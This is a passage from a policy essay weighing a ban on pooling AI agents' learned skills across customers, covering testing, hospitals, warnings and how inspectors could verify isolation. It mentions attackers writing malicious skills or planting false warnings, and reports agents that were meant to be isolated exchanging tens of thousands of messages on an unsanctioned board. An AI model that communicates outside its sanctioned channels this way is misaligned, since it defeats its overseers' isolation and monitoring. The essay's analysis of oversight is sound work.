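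A hub can scan a file for malware, but it can't tell from the scan whether a lesson came from somebody's sessions. The attacks also show that the rule would miss a serious danger of shared skills, because an attacker can write a malicious skill from scratch without pooling anyone's experience. If companies could no longer run tested libraries, some users might turn to public hubs, where the skills could be less reliable.

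A better rule would distinguish between a person choosing a skill and software spreading it automatically. It could leave individual publishing alone but cover any service that collects lessons from agents and sends them to other users by default. It would still miss a popular skill that made every agent post its lessons to a public folder each evening and load everyone else's each morning, creating a pool that no company runs. The rule could require hubs to reject such skills, since recognising them is easier than tracing where an ordinary skill came from. Users could still get them elsewhere, so the rule would reduce this kind of pooling but not end it.

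### Retraining on users' sessions

A ban that covered only stored notes would restrict a nightly library update, but companies could still pool experience by training their next model on customers' sessions. That model would carry the same lessons to every user.

Companies test new models thoroughly before release, but SkillClaw also tests its edits before release, so testing doesn't by itself justify treating the two differently. If SkillClaw's tests are too narrow, that is a reason to require better ones, whether the library's lessons come from one customer or many.

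Time is a better justification. Suppose one company releases a new model every 120 days after testing it around the clock for three weeks, while another updates its library every night after eight hours of tests. Over the 120 days, the library gets more testing in total:

library: 120 × 8 = 960 hours

new model: 21 × 24 = 504 hours

But nobody tests any version of the library for more than eight hours. A fault that takes two days of work to appear could show up in the model's tests but would escape every nightly test. Outside researchers also have months to study the model, while each version of the library may last only a day.

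Pooled memory has some advantages over retraining. A nightly update to the notes may change a few lines, whereas retraining can alter the model's behaviour everywhere, so the longer test of a retrained model has far more to cover. A company can also remove one bad note without disturbing the others, but it is much harder to remove one thing a model has learned without affecting the rest.

The argument that retraining leaves more time for testing applies only to companies that retrain slowly. Cursor can release several retrained versions of its coding model in a day, which leaves less time for testing than SkillClaw's nightly cycle does. A consistent rule would set minimum testing for any update that carries lessons between customers, and require longer tests for larger changes. That would work as a condition of approval, but an outright ban that covered weights would stop companies from training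 on their customers' sessions at all. Supporters of a ban would have to accept that, or explain why a lesson becomes acceptable once a company has trained it into a model.

### Useful lessons that a ban would block

A ban would have blocked all seven edits that the validator accepted in SkillClaw's six-day experiment. Three were the first-night fixes for file checks and message summaries. The other four were about Git, a program that tracks changes to code. They covered preparing a file of changes when an agent lacks permission to upload them, checking for passwords and other secrets before sharing code, and copying a project into the right folder.

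Some of the lessons also made agents' answers more honest. In one case in the paper, a user wanted a phone that met seven conditions. The original agent could settle on a plausible phone too early. With the improved skill, the agent checked each condition against reliable sources, and if no phone met all seven, it said so and listed the partial matches. It's hard to see why a safety rule should stop other users' agents from learning to do the same.

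Warnings are a stronger case, because delay can hurt people. Suppose 10,000 users have installed a skill that steals passwords, and each user's agent independently has a 1% chance of noticing each day. If agents can share warnings, at least one will almost certainly notice on the first day, and the company can alert everyone. If they can't, the number of users whose agents still haven't noticed after 30 days is:

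10,000 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7,400

Supporters of a ban could exempt warnings and fixes, but exempting lessons that tell an agent to stop doing something would also allow many new abilities. For example, "Do not give up when the website blocks you" is worded as a prohibition but teaches an agent to persist. An attacker could also plant a false warning that steers agents away from a safe tool. It would be safer to let agents report problems to the company and have an employee confirm each problem before sending out a warning. Companies already handle many software faults this way. An engineer who reads a hundred complaints and corrects a port number is also pooling customers' experience, but few people would call that self-improving AI.

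If ten hospitals belong to one organisation, their agents can share lessons about a common treatment protocol as deployment memory. If the hospitals are independent, the rule treats them as separate customers. Each hospital's agent could still read the published protocol, because it didn't come from anyone's sessions. But if one agent learned that a laboratory reports a test in different units from the protocol, it couldn't share that with the other nine agents, even if all ten hospitals used the same laboratory.

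The rule could let independent organisations register as one deployment if they share a specific task and name someone responsible for the memory. The hospitals would qualify, but a company's entire customer base would not. The hospitals would still need to check lessons for local conventions before sharing them.

### What an inspector would need

To enforce confinement, an inspector would need several kinds of evidence that lessons from one customer don't reach another, and evidence from outside the company wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up development inside an AI laboratory.

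| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow records | Which programs can copy text between customers' stores, or into training data | Copying that the company did not record |
| Separate stores | Whether an agent serving one customer lacks access to another's memory | A maintenance program that can open every store |
| Logs of who wrote and read each entry | Which sessions produced a lesson and whose agents used it | A lesson that someone reworded and saved as new |
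| Planted lessons | Whether one customer's lesson changes how another's agent behaves | Rare leaks, and lessons that cross only when the company retrains its model |

METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A company's statement that its agents are separate therefore does not prove that they are.

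An inspector could test the separation directly by planting a lesson. From one customer account, the inspector would teach the agent an invented fix for an invented error message, then produce the same error from a second customer's account and see whether the agent tries the fix. The inspector must also repeat the error in the first account, because if the agent doesn't use the fix there either, the memory may have failed to store the lesson. A third account, at a company with no shared memory, would show how often the model produces the fix without being taught it.

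If a share q of lessons crosses between customers, and the inspector plants n independent lessons, the chance that none of them crosses is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1% and 300 planted lessons, this is about 5%. A clean result from 300 lessons would be good evidence that fewer than 1% cross. It wouldn't rule out a leak of one in 10,000, which could involve many lessons in a large service. Some planted lessons should be unusual procedures, because a system that removes customers' details before sharing would also remove invented names or codes. The inspector should also repeat the test after each new model, in case the lessons crossed through training.

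Voluntary access may not be enough for inspecting memory. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation into the agents on the message board, limiting the investigators to one week of a two-month incident and only a few days in its offices. An inspector would need the legal power to choose which dates, memory stores and accounts to examine. Otherwise, a company could offer only the ones it knew were clean.

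The logs are also difficult to read. METR's researchers analysed the agents' records with help from AI models similar to those under investigation. Their chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the newspaper that the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. An inspector could reduce this problem by relying first on records of which account opened which file, since these don't depend on an agent's explanation of its actions. They also reveal less private information than the memories do.

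Companies will want to keep much of the evidence secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thinks they were right. A pooled library raises the same conflict, because its lessons may be valuable to competitors. One solution is to show inspectors everything but let them publish only their conclusions. As a useful safeguard, METR's agreement also let it disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended heavily on that material.

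### What better drafting could fix

The rule's failures with hospitals, urgent warnings and automatic sharing through public hubs are mostly drafting problems. Lawmakers could define joint deployments, let employees send out confirmed fixes, and cover services that spread lessons by default. They could also cover lessons stored in a model's weights as well as those in its notes, though that would make a ban much more costly. Inspectors could check compliance if they had enough access, but it would be expensive.

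A ban on pooled memory would miss Anthropic's research agents, because they all belong to one employer and so fall within a single deployment under any reasonable definition. A rule could cover them only by considering what they work on. The ban would also catch harmless learning, such as the accepted edits in SkillClaw that teach agents to check that a file exists, which is harmless however many agents learn it. The number of people who share a memory is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to self-improvement.

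Whether memory is pooled across customers is a better guide to harms that require a second customer, such as leaked records or an agent wrongly applying one firm's conventions at another. Those harms could justify extra checks when lessons cross between customers. But if the main worry is AI that speeds up its own development, a ban on pooled memory would restrict office assistants while exempting the agents that build the next model.
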